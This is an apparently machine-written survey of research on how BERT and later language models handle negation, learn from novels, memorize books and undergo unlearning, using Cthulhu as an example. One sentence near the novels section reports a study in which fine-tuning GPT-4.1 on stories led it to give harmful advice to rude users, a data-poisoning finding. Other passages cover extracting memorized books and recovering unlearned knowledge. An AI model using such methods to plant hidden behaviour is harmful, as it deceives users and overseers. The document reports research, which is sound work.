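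| Change | BERT, smaller | BERT, larger | RoBERTa, smaller | RoBERTa, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doesn't like" in the first sentence | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| "isn't happy" in the second | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| Both | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "very happy" in the second | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

A model that handled negation well would have large falls in the top two rows and small ones in the others. The smaller BERT fails completely, since even the word "very" changed its predictions more than a negation did. The larger BERT's fall of 44.7 for a negation is only slightly more than its 42.9 for "very". Only the larger RoBERTa broadly passes, and it still repeated the verb in many cases where the text ruled it out. Missing context therefore explains some of the earlier failures, but not most of BERT's.

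### Training on negation

Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, trained the smaller BERT further on pairs such as "Humans have a rational soul" and "Humans do not have a rational ____". For the second sentence they used the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of "soul". This loss is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 0.1 when p is 0.1, so training lowers p. Other examples kept the model's ordinary predictions close to the original ones.

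Afterwards, the model ranked the excluded answer first in an average of 4% of negated LAMA sentences, down from 9%, and its scores on the original sentences hardly changed. For "iOS is not developed by ____", "Apple" dropped from first place to third, behind "Microsoft" and "Google". The 9% was already low, partly because BERT often failed to give the recorded answer even without "not". On everyday associations, the rate started at only 2.2%.

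Rezaei and Blanco trained BERT and RoBERTa to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation, or to detect when a negation had been added to the next sentence or removed from it. Both models improved on nine tests, though some gains were small. On questions about passages containing negations, the larger BERT's score rose from 48.5% to 51.9%. Both studies support the view that the weakness comes largely from how the models were trained, and that further training reduces it but doesn't remove it.

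### Negation in current models

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight newer models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models gave the same answer to the negated question in 37–71% of the cases where they had answered the ordinary version correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%, though neither is its company's strongest model. The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and clear, but hardly anyone would ask them, and a person might take "not" for a typing error. The rates therefore probably overstate how often these models mishandle negation in ordinary use.

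Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models on statements such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ____". The models preferred the right answer over a wrong one for 92–97% of the positive statements but only 45–58% of the negated ones. In at least 95% of pairs, adding "not" shifted the models' preference toward the correct answer, though often not far enough for them to prefer it. This is still a clear advance on the smaller BERT, whose predictions barely changed with negation in Kletz and colleagues' test.

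Both studies looked for the cause inside the networks. In one of Google's Gemma models, Yoon and colleagues found a part of the attention mechanism that normally draws on the word that determines the answer, such as "Spain". Adding "not" reduced the attention to that word from 36% to 9% when the model correctly changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the original answer. Zhou and colleagues found that attention in later layers made the original answer more likely again. Blocking that attention raised one model's accuracy on negated statements from 45.2% to 65.9%. The two studies disagree about what happens when negation works. Yoon and colleagues describe a model that suppresses the original answer and promotes an alternative it tends to give, such as Paris, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that models mainly form a representation of the negated idea, so that "not gas"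 leads to "solid".

The wording of a negation can also matter a great deal. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy when the same negation is written as a prefix instead of the word "not".

### "Cthulhu does not have ____"

If BERT completed this sentence with "tentacles", that would be evidence for the association, because BERT would have made the link despite a word that should rule it out. It would also be evidence against the stronger claim that BERT knows Cthulhu has tentacles, because the association would have led it to a false statement. Judging by the results for robins and beagles, BERT would most likely answer "tentacles" if the association is strong.

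As in the test without "not", though, comparing "tentacles" with "fangs" is better than relying on a single answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "Cthulhu has" the probabilities are 0.06 for "tentacles" and 0.003 for "fangs", a ratio of 20. After "Cthulhu does not have" they are 0.02 and 0.002, a ratio of 10. Adding "not" has halved the ratio, a change in the right direction that also occurs in some newer models. But the false ending is still ten times as probable as the true one, and a model that handled "not" correctly would give a ratio below one. The tester should also try an addition that keeps the meaning, such as "Cthulhu really does have ____", in case any change to the sentence lowers the ratio.

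This comparison still has the problem that nobody has much reason to deny that Cthulhu has fangs. Adding "Cthulhu has tentacles" beforehand would make the situation clearer, but it would also leak the answer. A contrast with another monster avoids this:

- "Unlike Dracula, Cthulhu has ____"
- "Unlike Dracula, Cthulhu does not have ____"

Both names appear in each sentence, but "tentacles" is a natural ending for the first and "fangs" for the second. If BERT's predictions depended only on its associations with the names, it would probably rank the same word higher both times. If it ranked "tentacles" higher in the first sentence and "fangs" higher in the second, and the result held for other pairs of monsters, then how BERT used its associations would depend on what the sentence asserted.

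## What BERT learns from novels

All the tests so far varied the sentences given to a trained model, whereas Roland and So varied the training text. They trained one BERT model on Wikipedia alone and another on Wikipedia and novels, then gave both the same gaps to fill. Differences between the two models' predictions are evidence of what the novels contributed, which is hard to work out from a single model.

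### Two models and two kinds of text

Both models have the design of the smaller BERT and learned from 2 billion words. The Wiki Model, as Roland and So call it, learned only from Wikipedia. The Full Model learned from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels, roughly the mixture used for the original BERT.

Comparing two models that both learned from Wikipedia removes much of what they have in common and leaves the effect of the novels. A model trained on novels alone would also have had to learn English from them, and most of that English is the same as Wikipedia's.

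Comparing the two models measures the effect of replacing a quarter of the Wikipedia text with novels. If the Full Model is worse at some word, the missing articles may be the cause, rather than the novels. A third model, trained on only the 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, would help to separate the two effects. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and models that start from different random weights differ a little even when trained on the same text. This is unlikely to explain a large gap in accuracy, but it could affect the results for individual words.

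Roland and So collected their novels again from Smashwords, the self-publishing website that supplied the original BooksCorpus. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined the original files and found that 26.1% were romance, 13.6% fantasy and 4.1% horror. A separate vampire category contained 600 books, so BERT had many more chances to learn about Dracula's fangs than the size of the horror category suggests. BooksCorpus was meant to include only free books of at least 20,000 words, so a short story like Lovecraft's could have got in only as part of a longer book.

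### A gain of one bit per word

Roland and So set aside 10% of the Wikipedia articles and 10% of the novels before training, for testing. They took 100-word passages from these, hid one word at a time, and counted how often each model's top prediction was the original word. They also computed the average loss, which BERT's training is designed to lower.

| Test text | Measure | Wiki Model | Full Model |
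|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Accuracy | 65% | 63% |
| Wikipedia | Loss | 1.72 | 1.88 |
| Novels | Accuracy | 54% | 66% |
| Novels | Loss | 2.38 | 1.66 |

The Full Model's loss on novels is about 0.71 lower. BERT's loss uses natural logarithms, so dividing the difference by the natural log of 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits. Allowing for rounding, the result is 1.03 bits per word, which Roland and So describe as the information that fiction added. The typical probability of the hidden word (the geometric mean) roughly doubled on novels, from about 0.09 to 0.19. On Wikipedia it fell from about 0.18 to 0.15, a decrease of 0.23 bits.

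The gain is an average over all the words in the test passages, so we can't tell from it what kind of information the model got from the novels. A model can improve its predictions a good deal by learning that fiction has short sentences, quotation marks and contractions. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *FictionalQA*, when they trained models on documents about invented events. The models got better at predicting related documents and answering questions about the events, but some results suggested that they might be relying on general patterns in the documents rather than the facts in them.

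Style is an even more likely explanation for Roland and So's result, because the test novels were not in the training text, so neither model could have learned their plots. The main exception is a series with some volumes in the training text and others in the test set. Bandy and Vincent found that nothing in the original collection identified books that shared an author or characters. Among the free books on Smashwords in 2021, the most prolific tenth of authors had written 43% of the titles, so some overlap between the two sets is likely.

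Whether novels help a model also depends on the test. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues gave a Norwegian model with 7 billion weights extra training on different kinds of text. Newspapers raised its average score on 28 tasks by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%, but fiction lowered it by 1.40%. The model trained on fiction did produce more varied text. Few of the tasks had much to do with stories, so the drop in score is similar to the Full Model's slightly lower accuracy on Wikipedia.

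### Pronouns, dialogue and names

The Full Model was worse at Wikipedia overall, but it was consistently better at about thirty words. Roland and So found these by comparing the two models' losses on each word in the Wikipedia passages, using a t-test corrected for the large number of words. Many are pronouns, such as "you", "she" and "him". Others are common in dialogue ("say", "asks") or express possibility ("could", "would"), and a few relate to thought and perception, such as "know", "want" and "eyes". The list also contains "scorer" and the signs for pounds and euros, which are harder to connect with fiction.

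Two proper names, "Michelle" and "Ronnie", were among the five words on which the Full Model did worst compared with the Wiki Model. A Wikipedia article about a real Michelle often gives her surname and occupation, while a novelist can give the name to any character. The Wiki Model also had a third more Wikipedia text from which to learn such links. Either difference might explain the result, and both could matter for Cthulhu, which is also a name. Novels might improve BERT's predictions of the language of monster stories without making it any better at telling one monster from another.

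Roland and So also generated sentences by hiding and refilling one random word at a time, hundreds of times. The Wiki Model produced statements about elections, hit singles and the number of eggs in a nest. About half of the Full Model's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions.

Finally, they ranked the passages from the test novels by how much better the Full Model predicted them, and kept the highest-ranked passage from each of up to fifty authors. All of these passages have several characters talking, thinking or touching, and nearly all come from a turning point in the story. Comparing them with a random sample of passages from the same books would make this more informative. Romance novels are full of couples talking, so many of the random passages would probably have several characters too.

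### Measurement and literary interpretation

Roland and So interpret these results using two literary theorists' accounts of fictional characters. Catherine Gallagher describes characters in novels as nobody in particular, because their names seem to refer to real people but don't. James Phelan emphasizes that readers treat characters as "somebody", with aims of their own, while remembering that an author invented them. Roland and So argue that BERT has learned the rules of Phelan's "somebody". A pronoun such as "she" usually refers to a person the text has already introduced, so they take better predictions of pronouns as a sign that the model has become better at keeping track of people in a text.

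A simpler explanation is that words like "you" and "she" are much more common in novels than in an encyclopedia, so the Full Model was trained on more examples of them. To test Roland and So's interpretation, one could hide pronouns in passages about a man and a woman and check whether the model gives "she" a higher probability than "he" when the woman is the one acting. More training on pronouns in general should make both words more likely, but wouldn't by itself help the model predict which one is correct.

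The measurements are good evidence that a model's predictions depend on the kind of text it was trained on, but much weaker evidence that the model represents fictional people as having identities and intentions.

### The same design for Cthulhu

The study doesn't test whether BERT links a named creature to its features. One way to test this would be to have Roland and So's two models complete "Cthulhu has many ____". A higher baseline-corrected score for "tentacles" in the Full Model would suggest that the novels had strengthened the association. But the two models were trained on different amounts of Wikipedia, and the article on Cthulhu may have been in only one of the samples.

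It would be better to change only the passages about Cthulhu. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did something similar with facts in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They chose trivia questions, such as where Dante was born, and removed every document that mentioned both the subject (Dante) and the answer (Florence). Then they trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on the remaining text. It did much worse than a model trained on all the text, but mainly on questions for which they had removed many documents.

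Removing documents also leaves a model with less text, in this case about 30% less. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a study of grammar. They removed 60,000 chosen sentences and trained a new model with the same starting weights and the same order of training text. They trained a comparison model without 60,000 random sentences of matching length and similar word frequency. They repeated this for five sets of starting weights.

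A Cthulhu experiment could combine these methods. The scores below are invented:

| Training text | Score for "tentacles" after "Cthulhu" |
|---|---|
| Complete | 3.4 |
| Without a matched random set of passages | 3.3 |
| Without passages that mention both Cthulhu and tentacles, squid or octopuses | 2.6 |
| Without any passages that mention Cthulhu | 2.3 |

"Cthulhu" is a made-up word to a model trained on text that never mentions it. That model's score of 2.3 must come from the spelling of the name and the rest of the sentence. No other made-up name would give such an exact comparison. Training on text about Cthulhu adds another 1.1. Removing the passages that mention both the monster and its features lowers the score by 0.8, compared with 0.1 for removing random passages, so about 0.7 depends on the content of those passages. The tester could measure how much of this came from fiction by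 removing such passages only from the novels, then only from Wikipedia.

The remaining 0.3 would have to come from passages that mention Cthulhu without its tentacles, perhaps ones that place it in the sea. Dai and colleagues found that such indirect evidence can matter a lot. They removed training sentences in which their filters had not detected the grammatical construction in question. They chose these sentences with influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how strongly each training sentence affects a prediction. Removing them lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing random sentences did. The same method might show that BERT's predictions about Cthulhu depend partly on descriptions of other tentacled gods.

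The main risk is that Cthulhu is too rare. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the original text contained few relevant documents, both models did badly and removing the documents made little difference. A similar result for Cthulhu would suggest that BERT had not learned the association.

Adding text about invented monsters would avoid this problem. In one version, Vorthag has tentacles and another monster, Ulmeth, has fangs. In a second, they swap features. If BERT's predictions swapped too, the spelling of the names couldn't be the reason. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that models learned more about invented events from varied documents than from structured lists of facts, so the monsters should appear in stories, articles and blog posts. A much larger model may need only a few stories. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 began giving harmful advice to rude users after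 further training on 6,000 stories, only 100 of which contained a character who did this.

### Humans, animals and machines in science fiction

Liu and colleagues kept the model the same and varied the genre of the text to find out whether science fiction blurs the boundaries between people, animals and machines. They took sentences containing "human", "animal" or "machine" from 336 works of science fiction and 700 works of general fiction, and hid those words. RoBERTa then predicted the five most likely words for each gap, and Google's Gemini model sorted these into categories.

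Suppose the hidden word is "machine" and the predictions are "engine", "computer", "man", "child" and "dog". Two of the five are still machines, so the retention rate is 40%. The replacement rate is 40% for humans and 20% for animals. A prediction with a probability of 0.02 counts as much as one with 0.35, but weighting predictions by probability gave similar patterns.

The third measure, entropy, does not use the categories. It is high when the five words have similar probabilities and low when one is much more probable than the others. With five equally likely words, it would be log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

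The main retention and replacement rates, in percent, were:

| Hidden word → prediction | Science fiction | General fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Human → human | 54.0 | 56.5 |
| Animal → animal | 30.8 | 36.5 |
| Machine → machine | 25.8 | 30.2 |
| Machine → human | 16.1 | 11.6 |
| Human → machine | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Animal → human | 20.8 | 25.1 |
| Human → animal | 6.5 | 6.0 |

In science fiction, RoBERTa was less likely to predict a machine and more likely to predict a person, by almost the same amount. The entropy for "machine" was also higher there, at 1.85 against 1.74. Entropy did not differ significantly for the other two words. This fits the idea that science fiction often puts machines where other writing would put people.

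Animals followed a different pattern. Both animal and human predictions were less common in science fiction than in general fiction, so more predictions must have fallen into other categories. One of these was fictional beings, where the most common replacement for "animal" was "monster" in science fiction and "god" in general fiction.

The differences are modest. The significance tests treat every sentence as independent, although many come from the same book, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Liu and colleagues also interpret the difference between 6.5% and 6.0% as a tendency to describe humans as animals, but such a small difference is weak evidence for that.

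Individual examples show how strongly nearby words can influence RoBERTa. In a sentence from *Land Under England* about marrying a woman to a machine, it predicted "sons" instead of "machines", as the verb "marry" would suggest. In *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot", a character calls the human machine "terribly imperfect". With "human" hidden, RoBERTa's predictions included "sewing" and "washing". Because "human" is an adjective describing "machine" here, this is a poor test of whether the model confuses humans with machines. In the *Dune* sentence "Humans must never submit to ____", RoBERTa predicted "God" instead of "animals". It may have been completing a familiar religious phrase.

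Using Gemini made it possible to classify more than 100,000 predictions, but it also introduced a second model's associations. Gemini classified each prediction in the context of its sentence, created some of the categories along the way, and later merged those that overlapped. The researchers report that it classified over 98% of the predictions, which measures coverage rather than accuracy. If a science-fiction setting made Gemini more likely to classify a "servant" or a "guard" as a machine, it could create or hide a difference of four or five points between the genres. People could check for this by labelling a sample of the predictions without knowing which genre each sentence came from. They would first have to agree on how to label ambiguous cases such as Cthulhu, which could count as an animal, an alien or a god.

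### From *Pride and Prejudice* to *Flatland*

Besides filling gaps, BERT can estimate whether one sentence follows another. In the 2020 blog post *How predictable is fiction?*, Underwood used this ability to compare 32 novels with 32 biographies. BERT rated neighbouring sentences in the biographies as more likely to belong together. But it tended to give short sentences lower ratings, and novels contain a lot of short dialogue, so the result may have little to do with how predictable the stories are.

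Underwood's most striking example is a chain of sentences that begins in *Pride and Prejudice* and drifts into *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 novel about a two-dimensional world. By the fourth sentence, Mr Bennet is in his sitting room listening to a lecture from a translucent blue being with four dimensions. BERT still rated each sentence as a plausible successor to the one before. Underwood attributes this to each sentence picking up some cue from its predecessor. A much simpler method, which averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in each sentence and measured the distance between the averages, showed more clearly that something odd had happened.

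BERT's training probably encouraged this reliance on local cues. The false examples in its next-sentence training paired passages from different documents, which a model can often recognize by the change of topic. In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a smaller relative of BERT on the same task. It learned to detect a change of topic, and got 90.5% right, but it didn't learn what makes one passage follow from another. When tested on whether it could detect that two neighbouring passages were in the wrong order, it got only 52.0% right, about the same as guessing.

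The test also partly explains the result, because Underwood gave BERT two sentences at a time, so it couldn't compare the blue being with the beginning of the chain. A person who read only two neighbouring sentences might not notice much wrong either. But some later models struggled to detect contradictions even when they had the whole story. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) asked leading models of early 2025 whether stories contained contradictions. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, almost all of them did little better than guessing.

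BERT's next-sentence ratings are separate from its word predictions, so the *Flatland* example doesn't show that a monster introduced several sentences before a gap would stop affecting the word BERT predicts. A tester could easily check this by naming Cthulhu or Dracula at the start of a passage, adding a few neutral sentences, and ending with "It had many ____". If Cthulhu raised the probability of "tentacles" only when it was named in the same sentence, the association would be real but would have little influence on how BERT completes a longer story.

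## Recalling and removing novels in later models

A model that completes Lovecraft's phrase "pulpy, tentacled ____" with "head" may have linked Cthulhu with the anatomy of an octopus, or it may be repeating a memorized sentence. Most of the tests on BERT avoided this ambiguity by using sentences unlikely to appear word for word in its training text. Later models can memorize much more text, including some whole novels, so it is harder to tell whether their correct answers about a fictional world come from links between concepts or from memorized passages.

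### Guessing a hidden name

*Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could fill in a character's name removed from a passage of a novel, a task called a name cloze. Each passage is 40 to 60 tokens long and contains no other names. One passage, from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, describes a man and his family taking baskets of seed-yams to the farm, with the name "Okonkwo" removed. The researchers took 100 random passages from each of 571 works of fiction.

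The passages themselves give almost nothing away. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got every answer wrong. Always answering "Mary", the most frequent name, would be right 0.6% of the time. The results for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, two OpenAI models, and for BERT were as follows, in percent:

| Book | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98 | 82 | 0 |
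| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76 | 43 | 0 |
| *Frankenstein* | 65 | 19 | 0 |
| *Dracula* | 61 | 8 | 0 |
| *1984* | 57 | 30 | 0 |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 49 | 16 | 13 |

BERT clearly succeeded on only one book, which was in its training text. BooksCorpus was supposed to contain work by unpublished authors, but the researchers found *Fifty Shades of Grey* in a copy of it, along with Dan Brown's *The Lost Symbol*. BERT's scores of zero are less informative, partly because the other two models were told to answer with a name, while BERT received only the passage and could fill the gap with "he" or "she". It also could not give any name that its vocabulary contains only in pieces. And a model can associate Dracula with fangs without being able to name the character missing from a paragraph of the novel.

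Chang and colleagues treat a correct name as a sign of exact memorization. But a model could also recognize the book from its subject matter and then name the main character, which would be an association. This would work especially well for *Alice*, where one name is the answer to many passages. Their results suggest that models do something similar with dates. When GPT-4 estimated a book's year of publication from a 250-word passage, its average error was 0.6 years for the 10% of books where it had done best at names and 14.5 years for the 10% where it had done worst. The researchers suggest that the model may identify the book and then recall a fact about it.

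When GPT-4 gave a wrong name, it was about four times as likely to be one associated with the books the model had memorized best as one associated with the books it had memorized least (taking the reported log ratio of 1.37 as a natural logarithm). A model could similarly put Cthulhu into horror stories by writers other than Lovecraft.

### Copies on the web

To find out why the models were more accurate on some books than others, the researchers searched the web for ten-word strings from each book. The rank correlation between GPT-4's accuracy and the number of Google results was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books. Strings from the first *Harry Potter* book averaged 3,074 results, compared with 41 for *A Game of Thrones*.

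More copies probably help a model memorize a book, but the researchers point out that popularity could explain both numbers. A popular novel also has more reviews, study guides and quizzes, many of which describe its characters in new words. The correlation therefore can't show how much a model memorized from the book's passages and how much it learned from discussions of the book. The same would be true of Cthulhu, which appears in copies of Lovecraft's story and in a great deal of writing about it.

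### The same passages in translation

Translation changes the wording of a passage but keeps most of its content. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) repeated the name cloze with passages from 20 English novels and their published translations into Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. They also machine-translated the passages into six languages in which they could find no edition of the books, including Sesotho and Tahitian. They balanced the names in their sample because the earlier sample had too many passages about characters like Alice.

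GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, filled in 38.6% of the missing names in English, 19.7% in the published translations and 6.3% in the new machine translations. When the character's name was left in the passage and the model was asked for the title and author, it got 92.3%, 83.4% and 69.4% right. So it could usually identify the book from a new translation but rarely supply the missing name. The exact wording seems to matter much more for names than for titles, although poor machine translation may account for some of the drop in accuracy.

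The models relied heavily on the character's name to recognize the book. Hiding the name lowered their average accuracy on titles and authors from 63.8% to 33.6% in English, and from 36.5% to 6.7% in the new translations. The simple association between a character and a book still worked in languages in which the models had probably never encountered the text.

When the researchers also shuffled the words of each passage, accuracy at naming the book fell by only 3 to 8 percentage points in the new translations. They conclude that the models rely on memorized patterns instead of real generalization. But a model that could only reproduce a stored sequence should do very badly on shuffled text, while a model that associates certain words with a book would do better. When the models had to identify hidden names in English passages, shuffling lowered average accuracy by up to 11.7 points. That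 is a large drop on a task where even GPT-4o scored only 38.6%, so word order probably matters there.

### Extracting whole novels

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memory for wording directly. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

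p = P(t₅₁ | t₁ … t₅₀) × P(t₅₂ | t₁ … t₅₁) × … × P(t₁₀₀ | t₁ … t₉₉)

Even if every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires a typical probability of about 0.87 per token. They repeated the calculation every ten characters to the end of the book.

By this standard, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, had memorized about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book. Passages with a p of at least 50% covered 43% of the book. But for most of the 200 books in the study, extracted passages covered less than 2% of the text. Training on a book doesn't guarantee that a model memorizes it. Pythia 12B, a smaller open model, had *Harry Potter* in its training text too, but passages with a p of at least 1% covered 0.4% of the book, compared with 91% for Llama 3.1 70B.

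The controls make chance an unlikely explanation. When the researchers ran the same test on books published after Llama's training ended, only copyright notices and popular quotations came close to the threshold. They also had Llama 3.1 70B regenerate *Harry Potter* from its first few words, with a program that inserted chapter headings when the model stopped. The result was almost identical to the original.

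Sentences from *Harry Potter* are therefore nearly useless for testing whether this model links Harry with magic. A failed extraction doesn't rule out memorization either. The passages extracted with 50-token prompts covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, but those extracted with 800-token prompts covered nearly 80%. If Lovecraft's story is in a model's training text, a tester should write new sentences about Cthulhu and check that they don't closely follow his.

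The two kinds of learning are also hard to separate inside a model. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that memorizing exact text is tied to general language modelling and is therefore difficult to prevent. When a model recites a sentence about tentacles, it may be using what it has learned about sea monsters.

### Training a model to forget Harry Potter

Researchers can also try to remove an association and see what remains. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) trained Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, to behave as though it had never learned from the *Harry Potter* books. This process, called unlearning, took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for the original training.

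To make a model forget the Harry Potter books, training has to give it plausible alternatives from outside the books. Only penalizing the model for correctly predicting the books' next word can cause other problems. If the text is "Hello. My name is Harry", the penalty could damage the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves. If the text says that Harry's best friends are Ron and Hermione, lowering the probability of "Ron" may just make "Hermione" the top prediction.

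Eldan and Russinovich got these alternatives by combining two methods. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive terms from the books with ordinary substitutes, such as "Jon" for "Harry" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They put these substitutes into the text and recorded the original model's score t for each possible next word. They also trained a copy of the model further on the books and recorded its score r for the unaltered text. The replacement word was the one with the highest value of

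t − 5 × max(0, r − t)

As an invented example, suppose that after "Harry Potter studies", "magic" has a t of 2 and an r of 6, while "art" has a t of 3 and an r of 2. "Magic" gets 2 − 20 = −18 and "art" stays at 3, so the model is trained to predict "art" after the original phrase. The researchers describe their goal as forgetting the link between Harry Potter and magic, rather than Harry Potter himself. This is close to removing the link between Cthulhu and tentacles.

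For "Harry Potter studies ____", the probabilities of some possible next tokens changed as follows during training:

| Next token | Before | 40 steps | 80 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 0.2241 | 0.1828 | 0.0764 | 0.0000 |
| at | 0.1668 | 0.1463 | 0.2105 | 0.0938 |
| the | 0.0859 | 0.2003 | 0.2753 | 0.5735 |
| law | 0.0000 | 0.0132 | 0.0344 | 0.0274 |

"Magic" went from the most likely word to a reported probability of zero. But most of the gain went to "the", which could still be followed by "dark arts". The zeros can't be exact, because a softmax never produces zero, so they must come from rounding or a cut-off for unlikely words. "Magic" could therefore still be much more likely after "Harry Potter studies" than after the same phrase with an ordinary name. A baseline-corrected score would detect this, but the table doesn't include that comparison.

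In the researchers' broader tests, a score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007 on 300 prompts, while results on general tests fell only slightly. Asked to complete a sentence about Harry Potter's two best friends, the altered model answered "a talking cat and a dragon". This is wrong, but it is also an odd answer for someone with an ordinary name, so some link with fantasy may have survived. The researchers also found a few clearer leaks. For example, the model still supplied "Mudblood" as the wizards' insult for people with non-magical parents.

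### What the training left behind

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that the altered model retained much more knowledge of the books. They confirmed that it scored far lower on the original measure of familiarity, which gives credit for continuing a text with *Harry Potter* terms. But it answered trivia questions about as well as the original model, and slightly better when the answers were short phrases. The training had mainly stopped the model from using those terms in stories.

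Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, picked out the right answers to easy questions as accurately in the altered model as in the original. Further training on 8,000 sentences from the books also brought the altered model's familiarity with the books close to the original's, but some of that recovery could be new learning from those sentences. The probes are better evidence that information remained, although they can't show that the model uses it.

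*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that the altered model could still explain the rules of Quidditch and name the Quaffle, one of its balls, but attributed the sport to Terry Pratchett's *Discworld* novels. At least for that prompt, the association between Quidditch and the Quaffle had survived without the one between Quidditch and *Harry Potter*. A model could likewise associate Cthulhu with tentacles but attribute it to the wrong author. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples of questions in Russian that drew out basic facts about the books. But in Lynch and colleagues' tests in Spanish and Russian, the altered model was still less familiar with the books than the original, so changing the language didn't undo the training.

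Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested whether the way a book connects its characters and objects predicts what a model recalls. They linked 1,296 people, places and things in *Harry Potter* by how often they appeared in the same chapters. They then scored each prompt higher if it named more of them, especially ones close to the main characters. Across *Harry Potter* and a second set of questions about US senators, the average correlation between this score and correct recall was 0.39 to 0.51, depending on the model. After unlearning by Eldan and Russinovich's method, the correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.33.

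This would be expected if co-occurrence in the books had created links that the unlearning only partly removed. But the score adds up the names in a prompt, and a prompt with more names also contains more clues. The researchers tried to show cause and effect by rewriting prompts to name more characters or objects, which raised recall after unlearning from 0.11 to 0.69. This test has the same problem, because the added names are also extra clues.

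*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) reports that textbook-style chapters about *Harry Potter*, written by a model, worked better for unlearning the novels than excerpts from them. If the model had stored only passages, the excerpts should have worked best. The result fits the idea that much of the knowledge doesn't depend on Rowling's sentences, though the chapters may simply contain more facts for their length.

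Removing a text from a model is difficult partly because other texts contain the same facts. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a model in which each Wikipedia article has its own small set of units that can be switched off. Switching off an article's units removed most facts found only in that article but preserved those that other articles also contained. The model could still predict some facts that no other article stated, as could a model retrained without the article, presumably by inferring them from related text. A model with every trace of Lovecraft's story removed might still associate Cthulhu with tentacles because of other texts about Cthulhu.

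### Facts invented for the experiment

Invented material avoids this problem. If a model is trained on new stories about a made-up monster such as Vorthag and then links it with tentacles, the link cannot have come from earlier text. Swapping the features of two such monsters would also rule out the name as the source. With Cthulhu or Harry Potter, nobody can be sure of having found every earlier mention.

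Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, added invented passages to the training data of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training text and intermediate versions. One passage describes a government of Mars under a leader called Zorgon. The researchers then measured the probability the model assigned to a phrase such as "Zorgon's leadership" at the end of a sentence from the passage and at the end of a paraphrase. A third kind of test sentence required the model to combine information from several parts of the passage.

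Some models received the same passage ten times, 100 training steps apart, while others received a new paraphrase each time. The probability of the correct phrase rose immediately after each exposure and then gradually fell. It rose most for the exact sentence, less for the paraphrase and least for the combined information. But the gap between the exact sentence and its paraphrase almost disappeared when the training passages were paraphrases. Varied wording seems to help a model learn something it can use in a new sentence.

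Repeating the same passage produced larger gains at first, even on paraphrases, but the model usually lost them faster. The researchers described the loss with the formula

change in the share of the gain retained ≈ −a × log(t₂ / t₁)

where t₁ and t₂ are numbers of training steps since the gain reached its peak. The model therefore loses about the same share each time the number of steps doubles, and a larger a means faster forgetting. For the version of OLMo with 7 billion weights, after training on about 500 billion tokens, a was:

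| Test sentence | Same passage each time | New paraphrase each time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Combined information | 0.20 | 0.15 |

By the end of the measurements, the two kinds of training had produced similar overall gains. The advantage of paraphrases in the table was also less consistent in a later version of OLMo. In that version, *a* was the same under both kinds of training for paraphrased test sentences, but for combined information it was higher when the training passages varied.

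These tests also lack a control that the Cthulhu test needs. Training on passages about Zorgon could make "Zorgon's leadership" more likely in any sentence about political reform, even one that doesn't mention Mars. A rise in the phrase's probability after a paraphrase is therefore weaker evidence of a link than a rise measured against the same sentence about another planet.

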